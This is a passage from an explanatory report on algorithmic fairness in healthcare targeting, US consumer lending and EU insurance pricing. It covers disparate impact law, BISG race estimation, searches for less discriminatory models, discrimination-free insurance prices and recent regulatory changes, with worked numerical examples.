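Changing the target has a legal advantage over most other corrections, because the developer needs data on race only for testing, not to train the model or score patients. Two patients with the same records get the same score. The hospital can defend the change as better measurement, because the programme is meant for the sickest patients and spending is a poor measure of sickness. The retraining results support this argument without reference to race, since the top 3% of patients had 41% more active chronic conditions under the model that predicted conditions than under the one that predicted total cost. A constraint on the average error for Black patients would be harder to defend in this way, because the training objective would include race.

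The defence is weaker if the hospital chooses a target because of its racial effect. Suppose a hospital considers avoidable cost and chronic conditions equally good targets medically, and picks chronic conditions because that raises the Black share from 21.0% to 26.7%. The number of places is fixed, so some white patients lose theirs. Disparate treatment depends on motive, and the motive here is racial even though the model doesn't use race as an input. The hospital could once have cited an HHS provision that let funded programmes give special consideration to race to reach groups they served poorly, but LeadingAge reports that HHS removed it in July 2026.

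A correction prompted by a racial comparison is not necessarily suspect. By comparing Black and white patients, the researchers discovered that cost was a poor measure of need. The same fault affects anyone who has trouble getting care, including poor white patients, so a target based on illness should help them too. A white patient who lost a place to someone sicker would find it hard to argue that the hospital should have kept ranking patients by cost.

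An index that combines health and cost, like the one the maker tested, is more open to challenge because no weighting is obviously correct. If a developer adjusts the weights until the racial gap is small enough, there may be no medical reason for the final weights. It is safer to decide what the programme is for, choose the target and weights on that basis, record the reasons, and only then compare the results by race. If a gap appears, the developer can look for needs that the target fails to measure. However, a target chosen this way may leave a larger gap than another that is just as medically sound.

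## Consumer lending in the United States: searching for a less discriminatory model

Unlike the hospital algorithm, a lender's model usually predicts the right thing. The lender wants to know who will repay, and its records show whether past borrowers did. But many models can predict repayment about equally well and still approve quite different numbers of Black applicants. For years, American regulators expected lenders to look for a model with a smaller gap in approvals between groups. A federal rule that took effect on 21 July 2026 removed that expectation from the main credit discrimination law, although housing law and many state laws still allow disparate impact claims.

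### The alternative as a legal step

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 forbids discrimination in every kind of credit. It first covered only sex and marital status, and Congress added race, religion, national origin and age in 1976. Regulation B, which implements the act, long included an "effects test", another name for disparate impact. According to the law firm Steptoe, the official commentary allowed a practice with a disproportionate effect only if it served a genuine business purpose and the lender had no reasonable, less harmful way to serve that purpose equally well.

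As in employment cases, the last step in court is for the applicant to produce a less discriminatory alternative. Few rejected applicants could do that, because they would need the lender's data to train another model.

Lenders searched anyway, mainly because of regulators' examinations. The EEOC generally waits for an employee to complain, but financial regulators such as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) can examine a lender routinely, without suspecting a violation. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators about this work. Most said the reason for it was examinations, not lawsuits. One lawyer said that without the legal risk, "we wouldn't even do this review."

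### Guessing race from a surname and an address

Mortgage applicants can report their race, but other lenders generally don't have this information. To test a model, they estimate it with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). Census data show the racial make-up of people with each common surname and of each neighbourhood. For race $r$, surname $s$ and neighbourhood $g$, BISG combines the two:

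$$P(r \mid s,g) = \frac{P(r \mid s)\,P(g \mid r)}{\sum_{r'} P(r' \mid s)\,P(g \mid r')}.$$

Here $P(g \mid r)$ is the share of all people of race $r$ who live in that neighbourhood. The formula assumes that, within a racial group, surnames are unrelated to where people live.

Suppose 60% of the people with an applicant's surname are white and 40% are Black. The applicant's neighbourhood is home to one in 40,000 of the country's white people and four in 40,000 of its Black people. Multiplying the surname and neighbourhood figures for each group gives a white-to-Black ratio of 0.6 × 1 to 0.4 × 4, or 0.6 to 1.6. The probability that the applicant is Black is therefore 1.6 / (0.6 + 1.6), or 73%. The lender counts this person as 0.73 of a Black applicant and 0.27 of a white one.

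Weighting applicants by their probability of belonging to each race can hide a gap in approval rates. Suppose 100 applicants each have a 70% probability of being Black, another 100 each have a 10% probability, and everyone else is white. If the probabilities are right on average, 80 of the 200 are Black. The lender approves 40% of Black applicants and 60% of white applicants in both sets, so the true impact ratio is 0.67. But the lender sees only that it approved 46 people in the first set and 58 in the second. Weighting those approvals by the probabilities gives approval rates of 47.5% and 55%, a ratio of 0.86, so a model that fails the four-fifths rule appears to pass it.

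The CFPB published a paper on BISG, and many lenders took this as tacit permission to use the method. Black and colleagues think BISG also gives lenders a reason not to ask borrowers about their race. Lenders have no comparable method for most other characteristics, such as disability, and seldom test for them. One engineer said that firms mostly checked race and sex because regulators seemed satisfied with that.

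### Approvals and interest rates

Lenders test approvals, a discrete outcome, with the impact ratio. For credit scores and interest rates, they often use the standardised mean difference, which divides the gap between two group averages by the standard deviation $s$, a measure of how widely the values vary:

$$\text{SMD} = \frac{\bar{r}_a - \bar{r}_b}{s}.$$

If Black borrowers pay 13.2% on average, white borrowers pay 12%, and the standard deviation is 4 percentage points, the result is 0.3. Adding 100 points to every score doesn't change the measure, so it avoids one of the faults in New York's first draft. But it still compares only averages, so it would be zero for the eight job candidates whose two groups both averaged 50, even though one group took the top two places.

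Regression asks a narrower question, whether borrowers who are alike in relevant ways pay different rates:

$$r_i = \alpha + \beta B_i + \gamma X_i + \varepsilon_i.$$

Here $r_i$ is the interest rate, $B_i$ is 1 for Black borrowers and 0 for white ones, $X_i$ contains factors such as credit history, and $\beta$ is the gap that those factors don't explain. The regression works well when people set the price, as when a car dealer can add to the lender's rate, but it is much less useful when a model does. If the model calculates the rate as a weighted sum of credit score and income, $\beta$ will be zero in a regression that includes both, however large the overall gap is. The inputs explain the whole rate, but they may be proxies for race. The same problem arises with insurance premiums.

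A new model can also improve one of these outcomes while appearing to worsen the other. Suppose a lender has 40 Black borrowers who pay an average interest rate of 10%, and a new model approves 20 more at 16%. The approval gap narrows, but the average rate for Black borrowers rises to 12%, even though none of the original 40 pays more. A lender that looked only at average rates would wrongly conclude that the new model was worse.

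### Three ways to search

The oldest method is for the lender to remove one input at a time, retrain the model and check both accuracy and the gap. If accuracy barely falls and the gap narrows, the lender leaves the input out. This works for a model with a dozen inputs, but not when several inputs carry the same information. If postcode and distance to the nearest branch both act as proxies for race, dropping only one changes little because the model relies on the other. The lender would have to drop both, and a model with 500 inputs has 124,750 possible pairs.

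A second method is to train many candidates and choose among them. Developers make arbitrary choices during training, such as the random numbers that start the process, and different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals and groups. Computer scientists call this model multiplicity. The lender decides how much accuracy it is willing to lose, then picks the candidate with the smallest gap within that tolerance. These figures are invented:

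| Model | Accuracy | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 80.0% | 0.72 |
| Candidate A | 80.1% | 0.74 |
| Candidate B | 79.4% | 0.83 |
| Candidate C | 76.5% | 0.93 |

If the lender tolerates no loss, it has to choose A, which still fails the four-fifths rule. If it tolerates a 1% loss, it can choose B, which passes. It can choose C only if it accepts a loss of more than 4%.

Candidate models can also come from different families, such as decision trees and logistic regression. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* recommends comparing families first, because this takes few resources and fits how lenders already develop models.

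The third method makes the gap part of what the model learns to minimise. Let $f_\theta(x_i)$ be the predicted probability that applicant $i$ will repay, $y_i$ the actual outcome, and $\ell$ a measure of the error. Training with a fairness penalty then means solving

$$\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big) + \lambda\left|\frac{1}{n_a}\sum_{i \in a} f_\theta(x_i) - \frac{1}{n_b}\sum_{i \in b} f_\theta(x_i)\right|.$$

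The first part is the average error, and the second is the gap between the average predictions for groups $a$ and $b$. Setting $\lambda$ to zero gives ordinary training. Raising $\lambda$ narrows the gap but reduces accuracy. With a constraint, the developer instead sets a maximum gap $\varepsilon$ and minimises the error among models that stay within it.

The penalty uses predicted probabilities because most training methods need a quantity that changes smoothly, and the number of approvals jumps whenever someone crosses the cut-off. Equal average probabilities don't guarantee equal approval rates, so the lender still has to check the result at its real cut-off. A model that sets interest rates has no cut-off, so a penalty on the gap in average rates acts directly on what borrowers pay.

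Because this method steers training towards a smaller gap, it can find models that chance variation is unlikely to produce. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, written mostly by staff of the National Fair Housing Alliance, describes the same team's earlier work applying a related in-processing method to mortgage models. It reports that the method reduced racial disparities in approvals by 13% and borrowing costs for Black and Hispanic applicants by 20%, without reducing accuracy.

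### What lenders actually do

Most of the people Black and colleagues interviewed said their main method was dropping one input at a time. A former regulator said companies seldom go further. A few lenders trained thousands of candidate models and chose the fairest one whose performance was within 1 to 2% of the original model's. One engineer had used generative adversarial networks, in which two models train against each other, and found them far more effective than dropping inputs.

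Regulators never set a tolerance for lost accuracy, so each lender chose its own, and many chose zero. One vendor described modellers who argued that a difference of 0.000001 in a standard accuracy measure was meaningful. Another vendor pointed out that the same firms let a model's performance decline by 2.5 or 5% before retraining it, and asked why they couldn't accept a similar loss to reduce a disparity. Business executives make the final decision and can reject an alternative model and accept the legal risk.

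Some lenders hardly searched for less discriminatory models. A lawyer at one bank said that the bank often saw no value in testing a model whose inputs were ordinary credit data. Another institution regarded a model as low-risk if the disparities in its predictions were no worse than those in the groups' past default rates. That standard, like equalised odds, treats the historical records as neutral.

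Many institutions also keep the people who build models away from demographic data. A separate compliance team tests the model, and in some firms the modellers can't see the results. One engineer described being told to change a model without learning what was wrong with it. Some firms have begun to let one team do both jobs, but the team first builds the most accurate model and only then tests for disparities.

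One lender gave its modellers an automatic tool that estimates bias without revealing anyone's race, but limited how often they could use it. Its lawyer worried that someone who ran it 150 times could work out the demographic information. A modeller who keeps adjusting a model to improve one test result may also end up fitting it to quirks of the test data. Using separate data for the final check would solve that problem without limiting the search for a less discriminatory model.

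Lenders maintain these walls because they fear disparate treatment claims. Many believe that using race anywhere in model development is unlawful, even if the finished model never receives it. That belief rules out fairness penalties, though some legal departments accept using race only to compare models after training. Black and colleagues think the law is less strict than this, but they conclude that these fears lead lenders to use inferior methods that seem safest.

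The interviews took place before the 2026 rule and included nobody from smaller lenders or state regulators. Because their work is sensitive, the interviewees may also have made their employers' practices sound better than they are.

### What counts as an alternative

A rejected applicant who proposes an alternative model in court has to show that it works as well as the lender's. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) shows that good results on existing data can't prove this.

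They describe an absurd rule that approves everyone in the lender's old data who repaid, and everyone who has applied since. It is perfectly accurate on the old data and produces no gap in approval rates between groups on the new data, yet no lender could use it. Checking its accuracy on the new applicants isn't practical, because loans take years to repay and the lender never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid. A sufficiently complex model can memorise data in much the same way without looking absurd.

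Laufer and colleagues therefore define a less discriminatory algorithm by its expected future performance. A court must be able to reasonably project that the algorithm will be at least as accurate as the original and have a significantly smaller gap in selection rates. This requires judgment, for example about whether a complicated alternative to a simple model would work on new applicants.

A lender might also choose at random between two models that look identical during development, then learn from later applications that the other would have had a smaller gap. Laufer and colleagues argue that a court should use only the development data to decide whether the lender did something wrong, but all the data to decide which model the lender should use from now on.

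They also test the common defence that a smaller gap must reduce accuracy. Let a model's utility be its true positive rate minus $c$ times its false positive rate, where $c$ reflects how costly bad loans are. Groups 1 and 2 have $n_1$ and $n_2$ members, of whom shares $b_1$ and $b_2$ would repay, with $b_1$ the larger. In total, $n_+$ people would repay and $n_-$ would not. A rule with equal approval rates and at least the same utility exists whenever the original's utility is no higher than

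$$U^* = 1 - \min\left[\frac{n_1}{n_+},\, \frac{c\,n_2}{n_-}\right](b_1 - b_2).$$

Suppose each group has 100 people, 50 of group 1 and 30 of group 2 would repay, and $c$ is 1. A perfect model has a utility of 1 and a gap in approval rates of 20 percentage points. The highest utility possible without a gap is 0.83, which requires also approving 20 people in group 2 who would default, out of 120 who would default across both groups. A more realistic model that approves 85% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who would default has a utility of 0.65, far below 0.83.

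So the defence fails mathematically, except for extremely accurate models. But the rule that closes the gap may depend on who will repay, which no lender knows. The proof doesn't show that a lender could find such a rule from application forms.

Finding the best alternative is also NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case. But Laufer and colleagues prove that a lender with full information about its applicants could efficiently find an alternative as close to the best as it liked. If the law counts only significant improvements, a lender can't use the difficulty of the search as an excuse.

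In their experiments, they tried the simplest kind of search. They retrained ordinary models on random resamples of the data or with new random numbers, chose the one with the smallest gap out of 100 candidates, and tested that model on separate data. The table compares the chosen model with the average candidate when predicting high income from census records. The last column shows how often the chosen model also had the smallest gap on the separate data.

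| Model and search | Change in gap (percentage points) | Change in utility | Really the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, resampled | −4.5 | −0.011 | 73% |
| Logistic regression, resampled | −1.7 | −0.019 | 64% |
| Random forest, new random numbers | −0.6 | +0.013 | 30% |
| Random forest, resampled | −1.0 | +0.012 | 37% |

All four reductions in the gap were statistically significant, and only logistic regression had a significant loss of utility. But the random forest, the most accurate type of model and the one with the largest gap, improved by only a point or less. On a second, much smaller data set of German borrowers, where the gap was already tiny, the search produced no significant improvement. Retraining alone therefore seems too weak to fix a large disparity.

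The last column matters legally because a lender who searches honestly will often reject a model that later turns out to be less discriminatory. Laufer and colleagues therefore advise against punishing lenders merely for having considered and rejected such a model.

### Upstart and the disputed tolerance

Upstart, an online lending platform, considered applicants' education and employment as well as their credit history. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, calculated that a graduate of Howard University, a historically Black institution, would pay almost $3,500 more for a five-year loan than an otherwise identical graduate of New York University. Upstart then agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to let the law firm Relman Colfax monitor its lending. The firm published four reports between 2021 and 2024.

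The monitor found a substantial gap in approvals between Black and white applicants and searched for alternative models. Some narrowed the gap but were slightly less accurate. The final report recorded that Upstart and the monitor could not agree on whether such a model would serve the business equally well.

The monitor proposed accounting for statistical uncertainty, so that a tiny difference in accuracy would not automatically rule out an alternative. An accuracy of 80% measured on 10,000 loans has a margin of error of about 0.8 percentage points, so candidate B in the earlier example, at 79.4%, would still qualify. This standard is less arbitrary than a fixed 1 or 2%, but it allows the largest lenders the smallest drop in accuracy. With a million loans, the margin shrinks to 0.08 points and B would no longer qualify.

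### The 2026 rule

On 22 April 2026 the CFPB removed the effects test from Regulation B and added a statement that ECOA does not recognise it. CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) bases the change on the statute's wording. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that discrimination laws cover disparate impact when their text refers to the consequences of actions and when that reading fits the laws' purpose. ECOA forbids discriminating "on the basis of" race and other characteristics, and the Bureau finds no reference to consequences in that wording.

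The agency received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. Some pointed out that courts consider whether a violation was intentional when they set punitive damages, which implies that a violation can be unintentional. Others cited a 1976 Senate report that said courts could look at the effects of a lender's practices. According to commenters, one federal appeals court has held that ECOA allows disparate impact claims and two others have assumed it. The Supreme Court has never decided the question.

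The CFPB also feared that disparate impact liability would lead lenders to consider race when designing their policies. Interviews by Black and colleagues give this limited support. A few lenders did use racial data to choose among models, but many more kept such data from their modellers because they were afraid to use it this way.

The rule doesn't amend ECOA, so a rejected applicant can still bring a disparate impact claim and ask a court to reject the Bureau's reading. But the lender has an extra defence, because the statute protects anyone who relied in good faith on an official rule, even if a court later strikes it down. The loss of examinations probably matters more than the change to lawsuits, because many people told Black and colleagues that examinations drove their work. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency had already removed disparate impact from its handbook for bank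 examiners in 2025. Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission ended its own disparate impact enforcement in August 2026.

The rule also restricts special purpose credit programmes, ECOA's version of positive action, which let lenders offer credit to groups who would otherwise struggle to get it. For-profit lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible for these programmes.

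Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three others sued in Washington, D.C., in May 2026. Two of the plaintiffs, BLDS and SolasAI, are companies that could lose lenders as customers. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026) describes one as a provider of statistical analysis and the other as a software developer. The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and the two sides will file arguments until 12 January 2027. Consumer Finance Monitor expects the case to reach the Supreme Court, which it thinks may well side with the Bureau. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second suit in federal court in Boston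 in October.

### Mortgages and state law

Mortgage lenders still have a reason under federal law to search for less discriminatory models. The Fair Housing Act covers home loans, and the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that it allows disparate impact claims. Gillis, Stacy and colleagues (2025) think in *Algorithmic UDAP* that probably only Congress can change this. But unlike ECOA, the Act doesn't prohibit age discrimination, and it doesn't cover ordinary car loans or credit cards. The CFPB's rule therefore matters most for those.

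State law fills part of the gap. In July 2025, Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest. The attorney general alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for disparate impact and had used the average default rate at an applicant's college as an input, which put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. The attorney general also alleged that Earnest had automatically rejected some applicants because of their immigration status. The settlement required Earnest to test its models and improve its oversight of them. A college's default rate is a single input, so even the old method of dropping one input at a time could have revealed the problem.

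States can also use their consumer protection laws, which forbid unfair practices. A practice is generally unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. Gillis and colleagues stress that this test differs from disparate impact because it weighs harm against benefit instead of depending mainly on whether a better alternative exists. A lender could therefore lose even if no alternative model were equally accurate. Every state has such a law, but seven exempt most lenders.

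New Jersey adopted detailed disparate impact rules in December 2025, and the Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block them in September 2026. The association argues that the rules push lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). That argument is strongest against a lender that changes individual decisions by race, and weaker against one that compares several finished models and applies the chosen one identically to everybody. Lending also differs from hiring or a hospital programme because approving one more applicant need not mean rejecting another. But two equally accurate models will disagree about some people, and an applicant whom only the discarded model would have approved could object that race influenced the choice of model.

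## Insurance premiums: removing a protected characteristic from a price

An insurer's model, like a lender's, usually predicts what the company needs to know, because claims records show what past customers cost. But the insurer has to collect enough in premiums to pay its claims, so a lower price for one customer normally means a higher price for another. Since December 2012, insurers in the European Union have had to charge men and women the same for new policies. An insurer can comply by deleting sex from its model, but other traits then act as proxies for sex and restore part of the price difference. Actuaries, the statisticians who set premiums, have found a way to remove that part too, but it requires the insurer to know the sex of its past customers.

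### The end of sex-based premiums

In an example from Hardy's *Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2023), a man and a woman have identical careers and each retire at 65 with a pension fund of $1 million. His fund buys $6,500 a month for life, while hers buys $5,000, because women live longer on average. In car insurance, women usually paid less, since young men in particular have more expensive accidents.

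The EU's Gender Directive of 2004 was meant to end such differences. Under Article 5(1), using sex to calculate premiums and benefits must not result in individuals being charged or paid different amounts. Article 5(2) let member states make an exception where accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. Belgium used this exception for life insurance, and the consumer association Test-Achats challenged the Belgian law.

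In March 2011 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the exception, with effect from 21 December 2012. It reasoned that an exception with no end date contradicted the directive's aim of equal treatment. The judgment covers only sex, and EU law still lets insurers price by age.

The European Commission's guidelines on the judgment, from December 2011, still allow insurers to collect data on customers' sex and use it internally, for example to calculate their reserves. Insurers may also price on a factor that is correlated with sex if it is a risk factor in its own right. For example, they may price car insurance on engine size, even if men drive more powerful cars, but not on the driver's height or weight.

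The guidelines therefore specify which factors an insurer may use, but not how much it may charge for each. A model without data on sex tends to overprice factors that are common among men.

### Three prices

Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, define the problem by comparing three prices. Let $Y$ be a customer's claims, $X$ the permitted information and $A$ the protected characteristic. The best estimate uses everything:

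$$\mu(x,a) = E[Y \mid X=x, A=a].$$

The unawareness price leaves out the characteristic and predicts cost from $X$ alone. Mathematically, that is an average of the best estimates, weighted by how likely someone with those traits is to belong to each group:

$$\mu(x) = \sum_a \mu(x,a)\,P(A=a \mid X=x).$$

The discrimination-free price averages the same best estimates, but with fixed weights $P^*(a)$ that are the same for every customer:

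$$h^*(x) = \sum_a \mu(x,a)\,P^*(a).$$

Suppose a policy costs the insurer 100, plus 100 if the customer is a man, plus 40 if the customer has a certain trait. Half the customers are men, and 80% of men and 20% of women have the trait. This means 80% of customers with the trait are men, so the unawareness price for them is 0.8 × 240 + 0.2 × 140 = 220. The discrimination-free price weights men and women equally, so it is 0.5 × 240 + 0.5 × 140 = 190.

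| Customer | Best estimate | Unawareness price | Discrimination-free price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man with the trait | 240 | 220 | 190 |
| Man without it | 200 | 120 | 150 |
| Woman with the trait | 140 | 220 | 190 |
| Woman without it | 100 | 120 | 150 |
| Average man | 232 | 200 | 182 |
| Average woman | 108 | 140 | 158 |

The unawareness price includes 100 for a trait that costs the insurer only 40. The other 60 is a charge for probably being a man, and women with the trait pay it too. Actuaries call this proxy discrimination. The discrimination-free price includes exactly 40 for the trait.

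There is some evidence that this happens in practice. According to City, University of London's *Insurers and regulators must stamp out discrimination in insurance pricing* (2023), Lindholm and colleagues found it in a motor insurance portfolio. Standard models would have charged young members of one ethnic minority more than if ethnicity had not affected prices.

In the example, all three prices bring in an average of 170 per customer, which covers the claims, but a discrimination-free price won't always do so. If the trait cost 90 for men and 40 for women, claims would average 190 but the discrimination-free price would bring in only 182.50. The insurer could fix this by giving men a weight of 56% instead of 50%. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) calls the groups' actual shares the most natural weights, but says others may be justified,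 such as weights that make total premiums match total costs.

*Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (Boonen, Fan and Quan, 2026) classes the method as post-processing because it averages the predictions of a finished model. Unlike separate cut-offs, it doesn't need the customer's sex at decision time. The insurer calculates what the customer would cost as a man and as a woman and averages the two, so a man and a woman who are otherwise identical pay the same premium.

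This method fits the wording of the Gender Directive well, since Article 5(1) allows sex to enter the calculation and forbids only different results for individuals. It also gives the insurer a better defence against a claim of indirect discrimination. Men could complain that the trait raises their premiums, but the insurer could answer that it charges only what the trait costs, which is easier to justify than charging 100 for a trait that costs 40.

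### The gap that remains

Men still pay 24 more than women on average under the discrimination-free price, so demographic parity fails. The gap remains because more men have the trait, and the trait raises costs. If the price can depend only on this trait, the only way to equalise the averages is to charge everyone 170.

Proxy discrimination and unequal group averages are separate problems. If men and women with the same traits cost the same, the best estimate and the unawareness price are identical, so there is no proxy discrimination. In the example, removing the extra 100 for men would leave prices of 140 with the trait and 100 without it, but men would still pay 24 more than women on average. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2022) uses a model of this kind to show that a price free of proxy discrimination can fail the usual group fairness tests.

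In the example, the method narrows the gap between men's and women's prices from 60 to 24, because the proxy effect and the trait's real cost both raised men's prices. The method can also widen a gap. If the trait were more common among women, the proxy effect would lower women's prices and partly offset the trait's real cost, so removing that effect would widen the gap.

Another method does equalise the averages. For each trait, it subtracts the average for the customer's sex from the customer's own value. In the example, 80% of men and 20% of women have the trait, so a man with it gets 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 and a woman with it gets 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. A regression on these new values charges the man 178 and the woman 202. Both sexes pay 170 on average, but a woman with the trait pays 24 more than a man with it.

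Boonen and colleagues tested this method, which they call the orthogonal model, and described its predictions as gender-free. The final formula has no separate input for gender, but the insurer needs to know each customer's sex to calculate the new values, so Article 5(1) forbids the resulting prices.

They compared the methods on two sets of motor policies, using traditional regression and XGBoost, a machine learning method that combines many decision trees. These are the XGBoost results for the larger set, which has 100,000 policies. A lower error is better, and a ratio of 1 means men and women pay the same on average.

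| Method | Prediction error | Women's average premium divided by men's |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | 459.1 | 0.74 |
| Unawareness price | 462.4 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination-free price | 461.3 | 0.88 |
| Orthogonal model | 465.8 | 0.95 |

The errors differ by less than 2%, so an insurer has little reason to choose between the methods on accuracy. The discrimination-free price appears slightly more accurate than the unawareness price, but this can only result from imperfect estimation, because with enough data no price based on the permitted traits alone can have a lower squared error than the unawareness price.

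### Using data on sex in order to remove its influence

An insurer that has never recorded its customers' sex sees only that customers with the trait cost 100 more. It can't tell that 40 comes from the trait and 60 from sex. To stop sex from influencing the price, it has to include sex in the model and then average it out. But according to Boonen and colleagues, the Gender Directive has led many EU insurers to stop collecting this information. The problem is worse for ethnicity, because the GDPR restricts the data itself.

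Zhang, Liu and Shi (2026), in *Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes*, propose a way for insurers to calculate the price without seeing anyone's true protected characteristic. A trusted third party holds deliberately randomized records, each showing the customer's true group with probability $\pi$ and a wrong one otherwise, so nobody can be sure of any individual's group. The insurer sends the third party its customers' other traits and claims, and gets back the prices.

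Suppose there are 100 customers in the earlier example and each customer's sex is recorded correctly 80% of the time. Fifty customers have the trait, 40 men and 10 women. The records label 34 of them as men, with an average cost of 234, and 16 as women, with an average cost of 190. These errors reduce the apparent difference between the sexes from 100 to 44.

Because the third party knows how often the labels are wrong, it can undo the noise on average. When it trains the model for men, it gives each record labelled "man" a weight of

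$$\frac{\pi}{2\pi-1} = \frac{0.8}{0.6} = 1.33$$

and each record labelled "woman" a weight of −0.33. The weighted number of men is then 1.33 × 34 − 0.33 × 16 = 40, and their weighted total cost is 9,600. That gives an average of 240, the true figure. For the women's model, the weights are the other way round.

The weights also magnify chance variation, and they grow quickly as the noise increases. At $\pi = 0.9$ the larger weight is 1.13, but at 0.7 it is 1.75, and at 0.5 the labels contain no information. In a simulation with 5,000 customers, Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy fell only slightly when $\pi$ dropped from 0.9 to 0.8, but much more when it dropped to 0.7.

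The third party may not know how unreliable the labels are, for example if customers reported their own group and some made mistakes. In that case, Zhang and colleagues estimate $\pi$ from customers whose traits leave no doubt about their group. They tried this on 1,338 American health insurance records, adding noise to each person's recorded sex. The method underestimated $\pi$ at all three noise levels they tested, which does more harm than overestimating it.

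The approach protects customers' privacy, but someone still has to collect the data. It is also uncertain whether EU law would allow an organisation to pass noisy ethnicity labels to a third party, since a label that is right 80% of the time still reveals something about the person.

### The objection from actuarial fairness

Insurers have traditionally considered a premium fair if it equals the customer's expected cost. By that standard, only the best estimate is fair. A woman without the trait has an expected cost of 100 but pays 150 under the discrimination-free price, so she subsidises men. Saraste (2026) argues in *Health data, actuarial fairness and the hidden risk of discrimination* that insurers need accurate data to price risks appropriately.

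The practical risk is adverse selection, in which customers who pay more than they cost the insurer leave and those who pay less stay. If all the women without the trait gave up their insurance, the remaining customers would cost 217 on average but pay 183. The risk is smaller where insurance is compulsory, as motor liability insurance is in the EU.

One reply is that expected cost depends on what the insurer knows. Every premium is based on an average over people the insurer can't tell apart, and an individual woman may cost more or less than the average woman. In her opinion in the Test-Achats case, Advocate General Juliane Kokott argued that insurers used sex as a convenient substitute for things that are harder to measure, such as how people live. An insurer that measured driving directly would have less need for data on sex.

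Another reply is that insurance is partly a social good, and that people should share some risks. Boonen and colleagues give the example of Irish health insurers, which charge everyone the same for a given plan whatever their health. Such a system usually needs payments between insurers, so that those with sicker customers don't lose money.

In the EU, the judgment has settled this argument for sex, which leaves a choice between the two prices that don't differ by sex. Neither is clearly better in terms of actuarial fairness. The unawareness price is closer to cost on average, but its largest errors fall on people who are unusual for their sex. Women with the trait pay 80 too much, and men without it pay 80 too little. Under the discrimination-free price, everyone's premium is wrong by 50.

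Competition is a more serious problem for the discrimination-free price. Suppose one insurer charges 190 to customers with the trait and 150 to those without it, while a rival ignores sex and charges 220 and 120. Customers without the trait go to the rival, which breaks even on them. Customers with the trait go to the first insurer, which loses 30 on each because they cost 220 on average. An insurer that voluntarily removes proxy discrimination may therefore lose money, unless its customers seldom compare prices or a regulator requires its competitors to do the same.

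The evidence from real policies is less clear. Boonen and colleagues looked at which customers would gain if an insurer moved from the unawareness price to a fairer one. With traditional regression, the change tended to attract customers who cost less to insure, while with XGBoost it tended to attract those who cost more. They did not model how customers or competitors would respond.

### Making a price insensitive

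Many premiums include an extra charge for uncertainty, so they are higher than the expected cost. Miao and Pesenti (2026), in *Discrimination-Insensitive Pricing*, developed a method for such premiums. They define discrimination as sensitivity, meaning how much the premium changes when the protected characteristic changes slightly. Instead of changing the pricing formula, they change the probabilities that go into it. If $P$ describes the real world, they look for the closest alternative $Q$ that makes the sensitivity zero:

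$$\min_Q D_{KL}(Q \,\|\, P) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \partial_A\, \rho^Q(Y \mid x) = 0 \;\text{ and }\; E^Q[Y \mid x] = E^P[Y \mid x].$$

Here $D_{KL}$ measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ, and $\rho^Q$ is the premium calculated from $Q$. The last condition keeps the expected cost unchanged for each combination of permitted traits, so that one group of customers doesn't subsidise another.

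Miao and Pesenti tested the method on a simulated car insurance portfolio. The protected characteristics were sex and marital status, and the permitted ones were hours driven and the value of the car. The premium was the expected cost plus a fifth of the average cost in the worst 10% of cases. The total sensitivity to both protected characteristics fell from 3.07 to zero. Correcting for several characteristics at once may be impossible, so they also offer a compromise that corrects for each one separately and then blends the results. The compromise left a total sensitivity of 1.64.

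However, the method doesn't remove proxy discrimination, because its last condition keeps the unawareness price (the expected cost given the permitted traits) fixed. Only the charge for uncertainty can change, so in the earlier example, premiums without that charge would stay at 220 and 120. Miao and Pesenti leave indirect discrimination to future research.

The result also depends on how the insurer codes the characteristic as a number. Miao and Pesenti code women as −1 and men as 1. If women were coded as 0 and men as 1, the sensitivity in a simple additive model like theirs could reach zero only if the new probabilities gave men zero weight. This is a considerable weakness for characteristics like sex or ethnicity, whose numerical codes are arbitrary.

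### Colorado's test

In the United States, Colorado has gone furthest in testing insurers' models for proxies. Its Senate Bill 21-169, enacted in 2021, bans unfair discrimination in insurance by race, sex, religion, disability and several other characteristics. It covers insurers' use of outside consumer data, such as credit histories, and of models built on such data. Discrimination is unfair if the data are correlated with a protected characteristic and the outcome for a group is worse than the data's link with insurance costs reasonably explains. In the earlier example, the unexplained part would be 60, because the insurer charges 100 for a trait that costs it 40.

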